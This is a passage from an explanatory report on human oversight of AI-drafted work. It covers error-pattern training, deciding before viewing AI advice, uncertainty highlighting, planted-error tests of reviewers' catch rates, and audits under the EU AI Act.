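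The two-hour training was about 30 times as long as the Estonian lesson and also taught pupils specific techniques, so either difference could explain the better result. Long training does not guarantee that people will detect errors. Wrong advice still misled the doctors in Pakistan after a 20-hour course, although that trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

### Learning where a system fails

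A reviewer who knows that a model often misreads scanned tables can check those tables and leave most of the draft alone. Cabrera and colleagues gave people using AI to spot fake reviews and to classify satellite images and birds descriptions of where the system tended to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that such descriptions helped people check for errors and decide when to rely on the system. They consider this targeted information more promising than general warnings, though the evidence is limited.

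Experiencing failures can also help. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later looked at more of the relevant information before acting on the aid's advice, but many checks were still incomplete. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends similar training, in which people who oversee automated decisions see examples of wrong recommendations and learn how to respond to the most common ones.

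Mozannar and colleagues used a program to find patterns in the errors of two AI systems, then taught people those patterns. The training improved people's accuracy when they classified images with an image-recognition system, but not when they answered exam questions with GPT-3.5.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may know that a model is unreliable on a question and still follow it if they can't answer the question themselves. They instead asked 20 people whether they would use the AI on each of 20 exam questions. After learning the same patterns that Mozannar and colleagues had taught, 18 of the 20 people were better at predicting where the AI would fail. The improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations), but some of it may have come from practice, because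 everyone saw the same questions before and after the lesson and there was no untaught group.

The lesson also made people's predictions less accurate on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for questions on moral scenarios. They seem to have applied some of the descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. A list of weaknesses therefore needs to be specific enough that two reviewers would agree on which drafts it covers.

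Stringham and colleagues also propose two measures for deciding whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct outputs that fit the pattern

Suppose a team finds 40 wrong figures in a year of AI-drafted briefings. Of these, 16 came from scanned tables, and the model read another 32 figures from scanned tables correctly. The coverage is 16/40, or 40%, and the error ratio is 16/32, or 0.5, so one in three figures from scanned tables was wrong. Warning reviewers about scanned tables is well worthwhile, but it won't help them find the other 24 errors.

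Better models may leave fewer error patterns to teach people. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five types of problem with an error ratio of at least 0.5, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. Both models are old now. A team that relies on a list of these problem types would have to rebuild it whenever the model changes, and the list may get shorter while the unpredictable errors remain.

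### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can use more of what they know if they form a view before seeing the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this with 199 people who made decisions about nutrition. Some had to decide first and could revise their choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. Others had to click to see the suggestion, or wait for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away.

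People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a team that introduces such a step should expect people to complain and take shortcuts. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, who may need the help least.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice seems most useful when people are in a hurry. In Swaroop's experiment, people who answered first followed flawed advice 15 percentage points less often with timers and five points less often without. The EDPS, though, suggests deciding first only for tasks that are not urgent, which is sensible where a delay could do harm, as in an emergency ward.

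People who have committed to an answer may also keep it when the AI is right. The radiologists in Agarwal's study did worse with AI predictions when they were already confident. If a reviewer is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, a procedure that leads the reviewer to keep every first answer loses most of the benefit of using AI.

A team lead can't write a whole four-page briefing before reading the draft, but could first note which facts should decide the recommendation and roughly what figures to expect. A lead who has written down "about €40 million" is more likely to question a figure of €400 million. None of these trials tested this shorter version, and it would be of little help to a lead who doesn't know the field well enough to have expectations.

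### Making a check cheaper

Some interfaces mark the passages in which a model has low confidence. Spatharioti and colleagues tested colour-coded highlighting with people who were using an AI search tool to choose cars, and it helped them notice wrong information. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that many organisations will offer this, because a company is unlikely to advertise its own chatbot's uncertainty.

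Highlighting can also draw attention away from unmarked passages, which is how the omission errors described at the start arise. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 44% of errors. With highlighting, they catch 90% of the errors in marked passages but only 10% of those elsewhere, because they skim the unmarked text. If the tool marks 60% of the errors, the reviewer catches 58% overall. If it marks only 30%, they catch 34%, and the team would be better off without it.

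Blanchard and colleagues find that the more reliable effects come from features that make verification easier, such as links to sources. Links help only people who use them, and people can't count on feeling doubt when they need to check. When 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT in the first study by Kim and colleagues, they kept its wrong answer in nine of 13 cases. Their average confidence in those nine answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than for the right answers they had accepted (5.97).

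Following a fixed rule is safer than checking whatever seems odd. For example, a team could require a reviewer to open the source of every claim that the recommendation depends on. To save the reviewer time, the analyst could give a page number and mark the supporting passage in the original document. The reviewer should read the passage there, because a copy pasted into the draft could also be made up. Analysts would spend more time on each draft, but they would have to read the sources and would notice a missing passage before the draft reached the reviewer.

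### Planted errors

Airports test their security staff with threat image projection. Software adds a fictional threat to the X-ray image of a bag at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they caught it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends simulated anomalies for people who oversee automated decisions too, because vigilance declines when obvious failures are rare.

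In an office, a colleague could change a figure in an AI-drafted briefing, add a reference that doesn't exist or reverse a finding, and record each change. The share of these errors that the reviewer flags is an estimate of the reviewer's catch rate. The colleague should also count false alarms.

A team needs to plant many errors to measure a catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches nine out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 45%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%. To have a good chance of showing that a new procedure raises the catch rate from 45% to 65%, a team would need to plant about 100 errors under each procedure. A small team could reach that number over a year or by pooling its results with other teams.

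Planted errors can also help estimate roughly how many real ones remain. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and finds six real ones along the way. If the real errors were equally hard to find, six would be about 60% of them, so there were about ten in total and about four are still in the drafts. That assumption is often doubtful. An error that a colleague makes up in two minutes may be easier to spot than a fluent confabulation, in which case the calculation underestimates how many remain. It is better to plant errors that the model has actually made.

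A planted error could reach a client, so someone has to confirm that all of them have been removed before the briefing leaves the team. Reviewers who discover a secret test may also feel tricked, so it is fairer to tell them that tests happen, but not when.

Planting errors is attractive partly because it makes errors less rare and gives reviewers feedback. The same combination reduced misses in Wolfe's visual search experiments but increased false alarms. None of the trials discussed here tested whether it would help people who review AI-written text.

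### Testing the oversight that the law requires

The AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but it doesn't specify how to show that the oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist to check, for example, whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure how many wrong outputs the overseers detect and correctly override.

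A checklist is cheap, but an organisation could complete every item while its reviewers miss most errors. The Estonian students had received information about ChatGPT's limits, and so could have met a loosely worded training requirement, yet they accepted almost half of its wrong answers. Direct tests measure whether reviewers catch errors, but they require people who know how to run experiments. Results from one use, such as hiring, may not apply to another, such as medicine, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after the system or the staff change. Small companies might not be able to afford such tests.

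Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment only where the checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but if the checklist gave a clear result that was wrong, no experiment would follow to catch the mistake. Planting a few errors in every audit would be a better safeguard, even if it gave only a rough estimate.

Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* on a 2025 seminar of researchers in law, psychology and computer science. They propose measuring whether overseers detect and override wrong outputs, whether they follow the agreed procedure, and how the work turns out in the long run. They also recommend comparing different designs for the overseer's job and repeating the evaluation as the design changes.

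The EDPS wants regular external audits that cover the people as well as the technology. One of its examples is an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing domestic violence risk. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether officers could detect the system's errors. If the system is right 95% of the time, excellent officers would agree with it about that often, but so would officers who approved nearly everything without looking. An auditor also needs to know how often officers agreed when the system was wrong.

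### Changing the situation

A supervisor can also change the conditions of the review rather than the reviewer. The EDPS recommends giving people enough time for the kind of judgement they have to make. Experiments with time limits produced the mixed results described earlier, but they didn't test the effect of giving an office's reviewers of AI-drafted documents an extra hour.

Extra time may do more to make people doubt advice than to help them tell right advice from wrong. Among the Estonian students, those who spent longer on the puzzles with wrong advice accepted less of it (a correlation of −0.41), but those who spent longer on the puzzles with right advice also rejected more of it (0.35). These are only correlations, and students may have taken longer because they were already suspicious. Still, a lead with an extra hour should choose which sources to open, because rereading the draft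 may just produce more objections.

Changes in staffing have more evidence behind them, though most of it is indirect. The comparisons of beginners and experts suggest that a specialist would catch more errors, but the researchers compared existing groups rather than assigning reviewers to teams.

Another option is to add a second reviewer, which the EDPS calls the "four-eyes principle". The second person can check the first person's decision, or both can judge the work without knowing what the other decided. Separate reviews prevent the first judgement from influencing the second, but they roughly double the reviewing time. If both people read the same draft in the same way, they may still miss the same errors, so it makes sense for one to judge the argument while the other checks the sources.

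Reviewers also need to be able to act on what they find. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. According to the EDPS, advisers could override the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this, so better detection would have helped few of those job seekers. The EDPS also describes a study in which 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests openly. A manager who wants to hear about errors should therefore tell reviewers explicitly that a late briefing is better than a wrong one, and accept any delay that follows.

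Disclosing AI use takes almost no effort, but in the closest test of it, telling the Greek teachers that an AI had proposed a grade did not help them correct the grade. However, the label gave them no new way to check it. By contrast, a lead who knows that an AI model supplied a list of references knows to look up each one.

An analyst could make an "AI-assisted" label more useful by noting which sections the model drafted, whether it worked from supplied documents or found its own sources, and which of those sources the analyst has opened. A team could test whether such a note helps by planting the same errors in drafts with and without it, then comparing how many errors reviewers catch in each.
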